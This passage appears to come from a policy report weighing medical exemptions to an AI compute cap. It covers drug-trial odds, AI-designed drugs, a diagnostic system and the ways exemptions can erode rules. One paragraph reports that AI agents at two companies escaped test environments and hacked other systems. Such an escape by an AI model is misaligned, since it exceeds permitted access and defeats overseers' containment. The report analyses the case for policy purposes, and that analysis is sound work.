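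How this compares with saving 3,000 lives depends on how long the patients go on to live and in what health. If each lives another 30 years at a weight of 0.9, the total gain is 81,000 QALYs. If they are old and gain three years at 0.7, the total is 6,300, about the same as for the psoriasis drug. Critics object that QALYs count a year of a disabled person's life as worth less than a year of anyone else's. A regulator can avoid relying too heavily on QALYs by reporting lives saved alongside them.

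### How often drugs fail, and how long they take

A drug that looks good in the laboratory goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it on more patients. According to a 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, development takes 10 to 15 years, and about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 is approved. About three quarters of development spending goes to drugs that fail.

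The odds vary with the disease. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* gives these estimates for 2000 to 2018, with the cost adjusted for failures and for the years during which the money is tied up:

| Type of drug | Chance of success | 95% range | Expected cost, millions of 2018 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-infective | 15.5% | 10.9–21.7% | 379 |
| Respiratory | 8.6% | 5.3–11.7% | 686 |
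| Central nervous system | 6.7% | 4.0–12.9% | 895 |
| Cancer | 4.1% | 2.2–8.6% | 1,209 |
| All drugs | 8.5% | 3.9–16.1% | 879 |

A tuberculosis drug is an anti-infective, so the hospitals could reasonably start from 15.5% rather than the general average. Cancer estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* followed 261 drugs first tested in the United States from 2007 to 2017, and 27 (10.3%) had been approved. Most of the others were still in development or had an unknown status, so the share eventually approved could be higher.

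*Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* assumes that a cell or gene therapy in phase 1 has a 10.8% chance of approval, rising to 16.0% in phase 2 and 44.1% in phase 3. These figures imply that about 68% of therapies prove safe enough to get through phase 1, but only 36% get through phase 2, where many turn out not to work.

All these odds are for drugs that already exist. The hospitals have not yet trained their model, let alone found a drug with it. If they have an even chance of finding a candidate good enough for human trials, the chance of success falls from 15.5% to about 8%.

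### Where AI has saved time

AI has shortened the work that comes before human trials. Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, reports in *AI Meets IPF* that it takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to a candidate drug, compared with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. If both figures are right, AI saves roughly one and a half to three of the 10 to 15 years that developing a drug usually takes.

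These savings came from models that already exist. A larger model could cut at most another 13 months from Insilico's design work, and only if it made the work instantaneous. An applicant who promises to bring a drug forward by several years must therefore expect the model to shorten the trials, prevent failures or solve a problem that had stopped other researchers. Each is possible but needs its own evidence.

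### The latest trials of AI-designed drugs

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), is the best test so far. IPF scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly, and existing drugs only slow it. Insilico used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that this took about 18 months, and that the drug then passed a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people.

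*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the phase 2a trial, which mainly tested the drug's safety. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. In the groups taking the drug, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one side effect or other medical problem, compared with 71% on placebo.

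The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml among the 17 on placebo. This is promising because lung capacity normally declines in this disease. But a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the difference between the groups at −10 to 250 ml, so it could still be due to chance.

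The highest dose may also carry more risk. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports serious medical problems in 7 of the 18 patients on that dose, compared with 3 of the 17 on placebo, though Xu and colleagues judged that few of the serious problems came from the treatment. The quality-of-life results were mostly inconclusive.

*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) describes a placebo-controlled phase 3 trial, now under way, of 320 patients at 47 centers in China, each treated for 52 weeks. The main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had given the first patient a dose. That was 15 months after the phase 2a results appeared, longer than the company usually takes to design a drug. The first patient will not finish treatment until September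 2027, so full results are unlikely before 2028.

Another candidate, Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with Schrödinger's software, which relies heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed. In June 2026, it beat a rival drug from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is reviewing zasocitinib in a faster procedure, based on phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects a decision in mid-March 2027.

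Neither drug yet shows that AI improves the odds of success. According to AJMC's 2025 report, AI-discovered drugs have failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs. Even if zasocitinib is approved, a regulator would need many more successes before it could assume a higher success rate.

These drugs are also weak evidence for an exemption. Insilico designed rentosertib before Evo 2 or EDEN existed, and its tools almost certainly used far less computation than any proposed cap allows. If the phase 3 trial succeeds, it will strengthen the case for using AI in drug design, but it will also show what developers can achieve within the limits.

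### Diagnosis with existing models

Better diagnosis could help patients sooner than a new drug, because the treatments already exist. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

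Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* how an earlier version worked. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model act as a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth tracks the cost, and a fifth checks for mistakes. The panel starts with a few sentences about the patient. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the panel asks the right question or orders the right test.

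Microsoft did not retrain any model to build the system, so a hospital could use it without an exemption. But the underlying model still matters, as the 2025 results show:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
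| o3 with MAI-DxO and no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The choice of model affected diagnostic accuracy more than the use of MAI-DxO did. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 percentage points, while adding MAI-DxO to o3 added between one and seven and also made the diagnoses cheaper. Across all the models that Nori and colleagues tested, MAI-DxO added 11 points on average, and weaker models gained the most.

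This gives some support to the case for more capable models in medicine. Both GPT-4o and o3 probably took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a cap at that level in 2023 would have kept doctors from having either. However, a better model is not necessarily larger. OpenAI trained o3, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering, and it has not published the size of either model.

The case for an exemption today is weaker, because o3 and its successors already exist. MAI-DxO missed 17% of the hardest cases and 20% of the emergency cases, and a larger model could improve only on those. A regulator should ask how the best existing model scores with the best instructions before crediting an exemption with any of that improvement. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) describes a separate study in *Science* in which an existing model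 older than o3, OpenAI's o1, outperformed physicians on difficult cases, including real ones from an emergency department.

Nobody yet knows how many lives MAI-DxO would save. Microsoft tested it on simulated cases and compared it with individual generalists, not with teams that included specialists. Every patient in the difficult cases was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a disease. Microsoft plans to test it on emergency patients at a hospital in Boston, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Until that test is done, an applicant has no good basis for estimating lives saved from these scores.

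### Forecasts that AI will cure most diseases

The largest estimates of benefit come from forecasts about future general-purpose models. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths. Suppose new treatments would prevent 30% of the roughly 50 million deaths from disease each year, and a forbidden model had a one in ten chance of making them available a year sooner. The expected benefit would be 1.5 million lives saved, 500 times that of the project in the first example.

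An applicant with a narrow model cannot claim this benefit, because the forecast concerns the far more capable systems that the limits are meant to stop. Amodei favors a slower pace even for those systems, and writes in the same essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use the time well.

Sceptics reply that trials and manufacturing hold medicine back, not a lack of intelligence. Trials take years because researchers must wait to see what happens to patients. A drug for a slow disease needs a long trial whether a chemist or a computer designed it, as rentosertib's 52 weeks of treatment illustrate. Manufacturing also takes time, especially for cell therapies that a laboratory must make separately for each patient.

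Access may be a greater obstacle. Antibiotics that cure most cases of tuberculosis have existed for decades, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year. Many of those people are never diagnosed or don't complete their treatment. A new drug would help patients with resistant infections, and a shorter course would be easier to finish, but neither would reach someone who lives far from a clinic. The hospitals should therefore count only the patients a new drug would reach when they estimate the share of deaths it would avert.

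The history of drug research also gives reason to doubt that better tools guarantee more drugs. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, even though computers have improved enormously.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and detecting a small effect takes many patients. The mathematics supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The Covid-19 vaccines went from design to emergency approval in under a year because they worked well, governments paid for factories in advance, and companies overlapped testing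 stages that normally run one after another.

But the vaccines also illustrate the sceptics' point. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, so faster design would have saved at most a few days. Almost all of the wait was for testing and manufacture. The trials were quick partly because infections were so common that researchers soon saw who fell ill. Trials for a disease that develops over decades would not have this advantage.

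A stronger reply is that if most drugs fail in phase 2 because scientists misunderstood the disease, an AI that understood disease better could prevent many of those failures. This could save more years than faster design would, since each failure sends a team back to an earlier stage. AI could also help recruit patients, plan trials and run factories. But existing models can already do some of this, and the phase 2 record does not yet show that AI chooses better drugs.

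Much of the estimated benefit therefore depends on whether more capable AI would reduce the failure rate in human trials. AI has improved quickly enough that a regulator can reasonably give this possibility some weight. But the estimate should include it as a separate assumption with a stated probability, because otherwise a speculative forecast could make almost any request look worthwhile.

### How applicants overstate benefits

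Because the estimate multiplies five inputs together, small exaggerations compound. An applicant who doubles every input makes the estimate 32 times as large, which would turn 3,000 lives into 96,000. Each input might look only slightly optimistic by itself, so a reviewer should ask for the source of every number and check them one at a time.

The number of deaths is the easiest figure to check. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors helped lead the rentosertib trial, puts the number of IPF patients worldwide at about 5 million and their average survival at 3 to 4 years. Together these figures imply well over a million deaths a year, about as many as from tuberculosis, which is hard to believe of a rare disease. A reviewer should use recorded deaths or an independent estimate instead of calculating deaths from the number of patients.

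A new treatment should be compared with the care patients will be getting when it arrives, including any drugs now in late trials. Applicants may instead compare it with no treatment. McTiernan lists three approved drugs for IPF, the newest approved in the US in October 2025. The two older drugs will soon be cheaper as their patents expire, and Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* reports that they would be hard to displace.

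The same problem affects tests of AI. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians, who could not look anything up. In the 2026 study, other physicians could use references, and the ratio fell to 2.3. On emergency cases it was 1.7. A reviewer should ask what the physicians were allowed to use and whether they normally work that way.

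Some claims depend on a measurement that may not predict health. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that its drug candidate rentosertib had potential to reverse aging (*Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal*). The evidence came from "aging clocks", which estimate a person's age from proteins in the blood. A younger reading does not establish that the patient will live longer. An applicant who relies on such a measurement should show that earlier treatments that improved it also prevented deaths or illness.

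Success rates that count trials instead of drugs can overstate a drug's chance of approval. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* uses a dataset in which 56.3% of phase 1 trials, 49.8% of phase 2 trials and 67.8% of phase 3 trials succeeded. Multiplying the three gives 19%, about twice the usual chance that a drug entering phase 1 wins approval. One drug may go through several trials, and success in one does not mean the drug passes the rest.

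Even honest applicants can copy a wrong number. *ERS Congress 2025*, a summary of a medical conference, reports that rentosertib increased lung capacity by 188 ml, almost double the 98.4 ml in the trial's abstract. Checking the original paper would catch such an error in a few minutes.

An application may also cite results from models that were small enough to be legal. The reviewer should ask which model produced each result and credit the exemption only with what the larger model would add.

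Finally, several applicants may count the same patients in their estimates. If three applicants each promise to prevent 40% of tuberculosis deaths, they cannot all be right, because together they would prevent 120% of the deaths that occur. Two effective drugs may save few more people than one. A regulator could keep a list of the deaths each approved project expects to avert, and credit later applicants only with deaths that the earlier projects would not prevent.

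## How an exemption can weaken the rule

To estimate erosion risk, a regulator has to predict what other people will do after the exemption, which is harder than counting patients. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that others will later make one you oppose. The two decisions need not resemble each other. Even if the hospitals can explain how their tuberculosis model differs from a chatbot, the risk depends on whether later officials and governments will act on that difference.

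Volokh also thinks that warnings about slippery slopes deserve their bad reputation, because the people who give them rarely describe the steps. For a compute cap, several such steps are plausible, and each would happen only under particular conditions.

### Why anyone would follow a rule that gives the wrong answer

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalization that officials follow even when following it doesn't serve its purpose. A minimum driving age of 16 stops some careful 15-year-olds from driving and lets some reckless adults drive. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP likewise forbids Evo 2, which is very unlikely to escape human control, and allows smaller biology models that someone might misuse.

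Schauer describes three ways an official can respond to these misfits. One is to treat the cap as a rule of thumb and approve any run that looks safe, but then the cap adds nothing to the official's own judgment. Another is to apply the cap as written and accept some bad results. The middle course is to decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule among those merits. Schauer calls this "rule-sensitive particularism", and a regulator who weighs erosion risk against lives saved is practicing it. Its weakness is that the regulator must estimate the rule's value again in each case, usually while dealing with a sympathetic applicant.

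Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of rules and standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever judges the act decides what a standard requires afterward. Rules therefore cost more to write but less to follow and apply, so they suit situations that come up often. Suppose a detailed medical clause costs $2 million to draft and $10,000 to apply to each project, while a full review of one project costs $200,000. The clause becomes cheaper overall at the eleventh project. Since only three of the biomedical models compared earlier exceed even the strictest cap, this reasoning favors a rule for the cap and case-by-case review for exemptions. But it covers only the cost of making decisions, and the harm from a bad precedent could be far greater.

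### Exceptions written in advance and exceptions added later

An exception in the original treaty may do less damage than the same exception granted under pressure. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, quotes Schauer's view that a rule can have exceptions and still be a rule, but not if officials may add new ones "at the moment of application" in light of everything that seems relevant. On this view, exempting protein models from the start makes the cap slightly narrower, but a regulator who creates that exemption when an applicant asks for it changes the cap and shows that it can change again.

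Finkelstein doubts that Schauer can distinguish the two, because an exception already in the rule is part of the rule. She thinks some exceptions are separate from a prohibition and leave it intact. For instance, the law of self-defense does not make murder any less forbidden.

*The Real Rules Have No Exceptions*, an online essay, takes a harder line. It advises someone who has sworn off cookies, and then finds the best cookies in the state, to treat even one exception as the end of the rule. This is less strict than it sounds, because the person could adopt a new rule that allows exceptional cookies, but it is hard to define in advance what will count as exceptional. An exemption for "models trained only on protein sequences" is easier to define than one for "projects of great humanitarian value".

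A regulator who promises never to grant exemptions has a different problem, which economists call time inconsistency. The promise becomes hard to keep when someone asks for an exemption. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard example in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain can announce that it will never build dams there. But once people live there, it will want to protect them, and they move in because they expect this.

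The hospitals could do the same by buying chips, collecting genomes and recruiting patients before they apply. Refusal would then waste that work and disappoint people whose names the regulator knows. This works only if developers expect the regulator to give way, so applications for facilities that are already built are the sign to look for. A promise to grant exemptions only under stated conditions may be easier to keep than a promise to grant none.

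### Precedent and equal treatment

Once one developer has an exemption, others can ask why they don't. Some governments may sincerely prefer a cap with no exceptions but consider it unfair to favor one field. Volokh shows with an example about school vouchers how a fairly small group of this kind can carry a vote. His numbers work just as well for a treaty with 100 member states, where an amendment needs 55 votes:

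| States | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no exemptions | medical only | all beneficial research |
| 20 | no exemptions | all beneficial research | medical only |
| 20 | medical only | no exemptions | all beneficial research |
| 10 | medical only | all beneficial research | no exemptions |
| 10 | all beneficial research | no exemptions | medical only |
| 30 | all beneficial research | medical only | no exemptions |

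A proposal to exempt all beneficial research gets 50 votes and fails. A medical exemption gets 60 and passes. The broad exemption then gets 60 on a second vote, because the 20 states in the second row would rather exempt all beneficial research than only medicine. A proposal to return to the strict cap gets only 50 and fails. The 20 states in the third row wanted only a medical exemption, but their votes for it led to the broad exemption, the result they liked least.

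Nobody in this example changes their mind. If the states in the second row preferred a medical exemption to a broad one, the second proposal would get only 40 votes and the medical exemption would last. A government worried about this mechanism should therefore find out how many other governments object to special treatment in itself. If applicants start citing earlier approvals instead of the safety of their own models, the mechanism is probably operating.

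Precedent can also lead people to request larger exemptions. If each exemption can be 50% larger than the last, a series that starts at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP passes 10²⁶ on the ninth increase, though no single step looks dramatic. Volokh describes an experiment that helps explain why people might accept this. Half the subjects preferred a mid-priced camera to a cheap one, but when the experimenters added an expensive camera, the mid-priced one beat the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a request for 10²⁵ FLOP looks moderate beside one for 10²⁶. A fixed ceiling on the size of exempted runs would prevent this growth.

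### Blurred definitions

A clause for "medical AI" could admit general-purpose models whose developers sincerely want to cure disease, as Amodei does. A series of small comparisons can also lead a regulator to exempt such models. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, point out that an orange is like a banana and a banana is like a cigar, but an orange is not like a cigar, because the two likenesses rest on different features. Similarly, a protein model resembles a language model trained on case notes because both serve patients, and the case-notes model resembles a chatbot because both learn from text. A regulator who approves the second model because of the first, and the third because of the second, will have extended a protein model's exemption to a chatbot. To prevent this, the regulator has to state which feature justified the exemption and require later applicants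 to have it.

New technology can also widen a definition that was once narrow. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape. It made manufacturers pay royalties on equipment for copying digital music, but excluded recordings stored on anything that also held computer programs. That exclusion covered hard drives, so when music companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not apply to the player. The court conceded that almost any device could now avoid the law by passing the music through a computer.

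An exemption can weaken the rule in this way only if its definition depends on a project's purpose or on a temporary state of technology, and developers benefit from qualifying. The clearest sign is that developers redesign projects to qualify, for instance by adding a hospital partner or a set of medical records to a general-purpose model.

### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains two exemptions for research, and people are already disputing how far they extend. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

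Both of the EU's research exemptions are hard to apply to medicine. A hospital may run a diagnostic system on live patient data in "silent mode", where doctors never see the output, and this could count as either laboratory work or a real-world test. A university that uses a commercial tool only for research gets no exemption, because the maker did not develop the tool solely for research. A charity that starts by studying a model and then gives it to clinics may lose the exemption at that point. Partnerships between universities and companies are common, and the EU has no single legal definition of scientific research for deciding which ones qualify.

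In 2026, the dispute reached the largest AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such internal testing. Reuters relayed a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

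The lawyers have a reasonable argument if the models had not yet reached the market, since the second exemption covers testing at that stage. Agents that break into other companies' computers are acting outside the laboratory, but this presumably doesn't count as real-world testing, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose. The Commission can point out, however, that the Act makes developers of the most capable models assess risks from a model's development as well as its use.

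The Commission may well win, and these exemptions only relieve developers of duties, whereas an exemption from a cap would lift a ban. But the dispute arose without any amendment to the Act. Legislators wrote the wording to protect scientific research, and within a few years lawyers were applying it to safety failures at two of the world's leading AI companies. If a medical exemption from a compute cap used similar wording, the same dispute could arise over a forbidden training run, possibly after it had finished.

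### Organized beneficiaries

Volokh observes that a new government program creates recipients and officials who want it to grow, even if the legislature meant to keep it small. An exemption could likewise create supporters of further exemptions. The people the hospitals employ to train the tuberculosis model, chip suppliers and patient groups would all have reason to support the next request. Everyone else would bear the added risk, but few of them would notice one more exemption.

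The signal sent by a first exemption may matter more than the money it brings its recipients. Legislators rarely know how strong a movement is, so they judge by whether it has been winning. If a cap that seemed fixed is loosened once, its other opponents may decide that a campaign is worth the money.

The lobby will be strongest where exempted developers expect to need further exemptions, and weakest where one hospital group trains one model and stops. Beneficiaries don't always want others to be exempted. A company with the only permission to train a large protein model would lose its advantage if competitors also got permission. The regulator should be more concerned when general AI companies start funding campaigns for medical exemptions or open medical divisions shortly before applying.

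### Suspicion among rival states

Governments that distrust one another need a limit they can all recognize. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station at noon. Many other places would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of the booth. Schelling called such a solution a focal point. He applied the idea to limits in war and noted that "no gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

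"No training above 10²⁴ FLOP" is a simple rule. If it has a medical exemption, governments also have to agree on where the exemption ends, and they may have different boundaries in mind. An exemption for training on protein sequences would probably hold better than one for "important" medicine, because everyone can see that protein sequences are a different kind of data.

A small loss of confidence in a rival's compliance can end cooperation. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, values being the only one to hold back at −20, and gets 0 if it abandons the treaty. It should stay only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be complying. At 75%, staying is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5. If a large exempted project in the rival's country lowers its estimate to 60%, staying is worth −2, and the government leaves even though nobody has cheated.

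An exemption can weaken the rule in this way only if the exempted model might give its owner a strategic advantage and the rival cannot inspect the project. A closed general-purpose model in a military hospital would cause far more alarm than a tuberculosis model whose data and training records are open to foreign inspectors. If governments begin to request exemptions of the same size regardless of the disease, they are probably more interested in keeping up with one another than in helping patients.

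### Harder verification

Once a cap has exemptions, an inspector who finds a run above it must also find out whether the developer had permission and whether that permission covers the run.

A dishonest developer could hide a forbidden run behind an exempted one. At 40% of their rated speed, 2,000 H100s would finish the tuberculosis model's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 43 days. If the developer reports that training took three months, the same machines could have trained a second model of the same size in the time left. To rule this out, inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing. Without the exemption, they would only have needed to know that something large was running, which the electricity bill would have shown.

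How much work an exemption adds for inspectors depends on the monitoring already in place. The MIRI draft requires approval for runs far below its cap, so inspectors would already be checking data and methods, and a few exemptions would add little work. Under a cap with no licensing below it, inspectors would have to build a system for those checks just to handle the exemptions.

A large number of exemptions can also weaken the rule. Volokh notes that judges sometimes abandon a fine distinction because it is too much trouble to administer. An overworked regulator might similarly start to approve every application from an accredited hospital, which would turn case-by-case review into a categorical exemption that no one decided to create. Shorter reviews and a growing backlog of inspections would be early signs of this.

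### Hardware and methods left behind

An exempted project can make a later violation cheaper. In another of Volokh's examples, 42% of voters would pay for street cameras with face recognition, too few to pass the proposal, but 56% would pay for cameras without it. Once the city has bought the cameras, 60% support adding face recognition, because the people who objected only to the expense no longer have a reason to vote against it.

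At the prices in the MIRI draft, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million. They could train the tuberculosis model in about 87 days, and in another 290 days they could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap, with no new equipment. A later government or a new owner could decide to do this even if the hospitals have no such plan. New training methods would also remain after the tuberculosis project, and they are harder to take back than chips.

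An exemption can weaken the rule by leaving the developer with general-purpose chips after the medical work is over. This risk doesn't arise if the hospitals rent time in a monitored facility that would exist anyway. The clearest warning sign is an order for many more chips than the medical work requires, which a regulator can check with simple arithmetic before granting the exemption.

### Twenty exemptions at 2% each

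If every exemption has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, and the chances are independent, the rule survives 20 exemptions with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The chance that it breaks is therefore 1 − 0.98²⁰, about 33%. A regulator who looks at each request alone would see a small risk 20 times and might never notice the total. These are the totals for other values:

| Risk per exemption | 5 exemptions | 10 exemptions | 20 exemptions | 50 exemptions |
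|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

Nobody has measured the risk per exemption for a compute cap, so the choice of row is a guess. The assumption that exemptions are independent is also doubtful. Volokh suggests that a principle may survive its first few exceptions, but that at some point people conclude that the exceptions have become the rule. If the risk starts at 2% and rises by half a percentage point with each exemption, the cumulative risk over 20 exemptions is about three quarters, compared with one third if it stays at 2%.

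The risk can also fall after the first exemption. If the damage comes mostly from showing that the cap allows exceptions at all, the first exemption might carry a 10% risk and each later one only 0.5%. The total risk is then about 18%, more than half of it from the first exemption.

A third possibility is that the risk from every exemption depends on whether the cap is fragile, which nobody knows yet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is fragile, in which case each exemption has a 20% chance of breaking it. Otherwise, no exemption would break it. The first exemption then carries a 2% risk, but the total for 20 is only about 10%. If ten exemptions pass without harm, the chance that the cap is fragile falls from 10% to about 1.2%, and the risk of the next exemption falls to about 0.24%. This is a reason to leave time between exemptions. The harm from one may take years to appear, so a regulator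 who grants ten in a month learns nothing from the first nine before granting the tenth.

### How refusal can weaken the cap

These figures overstate erosion risk if they compare exemptions with a cap that would otherwise last forever. People may repeal a rule if they can see that it causes deaths. Suppose researchers in a country outside the treaty train a model that the cap forbids and use it to find a tuberculosis drug. Newspapers in the member states would report on patients who died waiting for the drug, and voters might demand an end to the cap, even though they would have accepted an exemption earlier. Volokh acknowledges that blocking a modest step can make a drastic one more likely if it enrages people who think something must be done.

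Others may evade the rule, for example by underreporting their training tokens or moving abroad. Colleagues who think the cause is good might not report them, and the cap would then lose the informants who help to enforce it.

Refusing an exemption may also break the rule. If each exemption has a 2% chance of breaking it, granting 20 carries a total risk of about 33%. If each refusal has a 1% chance, refusing all 20 carries a risk of about 18%, so granting them adds only about 15 percentage points. If a refusal is as risky as an exemption, granting exemptions adds no risk, and if it is riskier, granting them protects the rule. Refusal is most dangerous when the public can see who is dying and believes that a forbidden AI system would have saved them. Advocates have not yet named a treatment that needs such a system, which suggests that the risk from refusal is currently low. It would rise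 quickly if they named one.

A written exception may also strengthen the rule around it. Holton discusses an old legal maxim in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, that one can infer a rule from its exceptions. A sign that allows free parking on Sundays tells drivers that they must pay on other days. A treaty that exempts protein models would likewise confirm that the cap applies to everything else. If the treaty lists no exceptions, applicants can claim that its drafters must have intended one for emergencies. Finkelstein mentions a door marked for authorized personnel only, with someone having a heart attack behind it. Most people would expect a doctor to go in despite the sign.

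Sceptics also object that people can make slippery slope arguments against any change. Schauer conceded in *Slippery Slopes* (1985) that the other side can nearly always produce a slope of its own. Opponents of a compute cap can warn that a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will become 10²³ and eventually lead to government control of ordinary computers, and the MIRI draft does allow officials to lower its threshold. A regulator should therefore ignore bare warnings from either side and ask which mechanism would cause the slide and whether its conditions hold.

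Rizzo and Whitman, who defend some slippery-slope arguments, set out three objections to them. If a later decision would be bad, people can refuse it when it comes. If the initial decision will lead to it, its harms should already count against the initial decision, which was therefore never attractive. And if people do make the later decision, they may have good reasons that nobody can see today.

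The first objection is the weakest here, because the officials who grant the tuberculosis exemption will probably not be the ones who decide the twentieth request. The second is correct, and estimating the risk of erosion is a way to account for it. The third deserves more attention than it usually gets. If ten exempted models prove safe and useful, governments might widen the exemption because they have learned that the cap was too low. That would be a sensible revision, and a regulator can distinguish it from slippage by checking whether evidence about safety came before the change.

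Past experience is a poor guide to how often slippery slopes occur, because people who believe a warning about one can prevent the slide. Rizzo and Whitman give the example that people who are convinced that early abortion leads to infanticide may never allow early abortion. Similarly, a ban's exemptions may have stayed narrow because someone feared they would widen.

### Rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) that if we follow a rule because it generally does good, it is irrational to follow it when we know that breaking it would do more good. He called doing so "rule worship". By this argument, a regulator who lets patients die to protect the cap has forgotten why the cap exists.

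Rule-consequentialists reply that an act is right if it follows the set of rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. Because officials make mistakes and applicants exaggerate, a society may end up worse off if its regulators bend the cap whenever that seems best. The philosopher Brad Hooker, who defends a version of this view in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), includes in the best set of rules a requirement to prevent disasters, even when that means breaking other rules. This answers the charge of rule worship in extreme cases, but it does not settle whether to allow a medical exemption, because a preventable epidemic and a loss of control over AI are both disasters.

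Critics answer that the theory collapses into judging each case on its merits. If one justified exception improves a rule, a second improves it further, and so on until the rule includes every justified exception. The usual reply is that each added exception also makes the rule harder to learn, to apply and to trust others to follow. These difficulties are unusually serious for a compute cap, because rival governments must be able to check one another's compliance.

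The two sides disagree less in practice than they appear to. Smart would count every consequence of an exemption, including the precedent and the suspicion it creates, so a regulator who followed him could still refuse the hospitals. The difference is clearer when the exemption is secret. No applicant could cite it and no rival would know about it, so most of the case against it disappears on Smart's reasoning. A rule-consequentialist would ask what would happen if regulators generally thought secret exemptions were permissible. Every government would then have to assume that its rivals were granting them, and the cap would lose much of its value even if none were.

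## Medical exemptions from other bans that stayed narrow or ended

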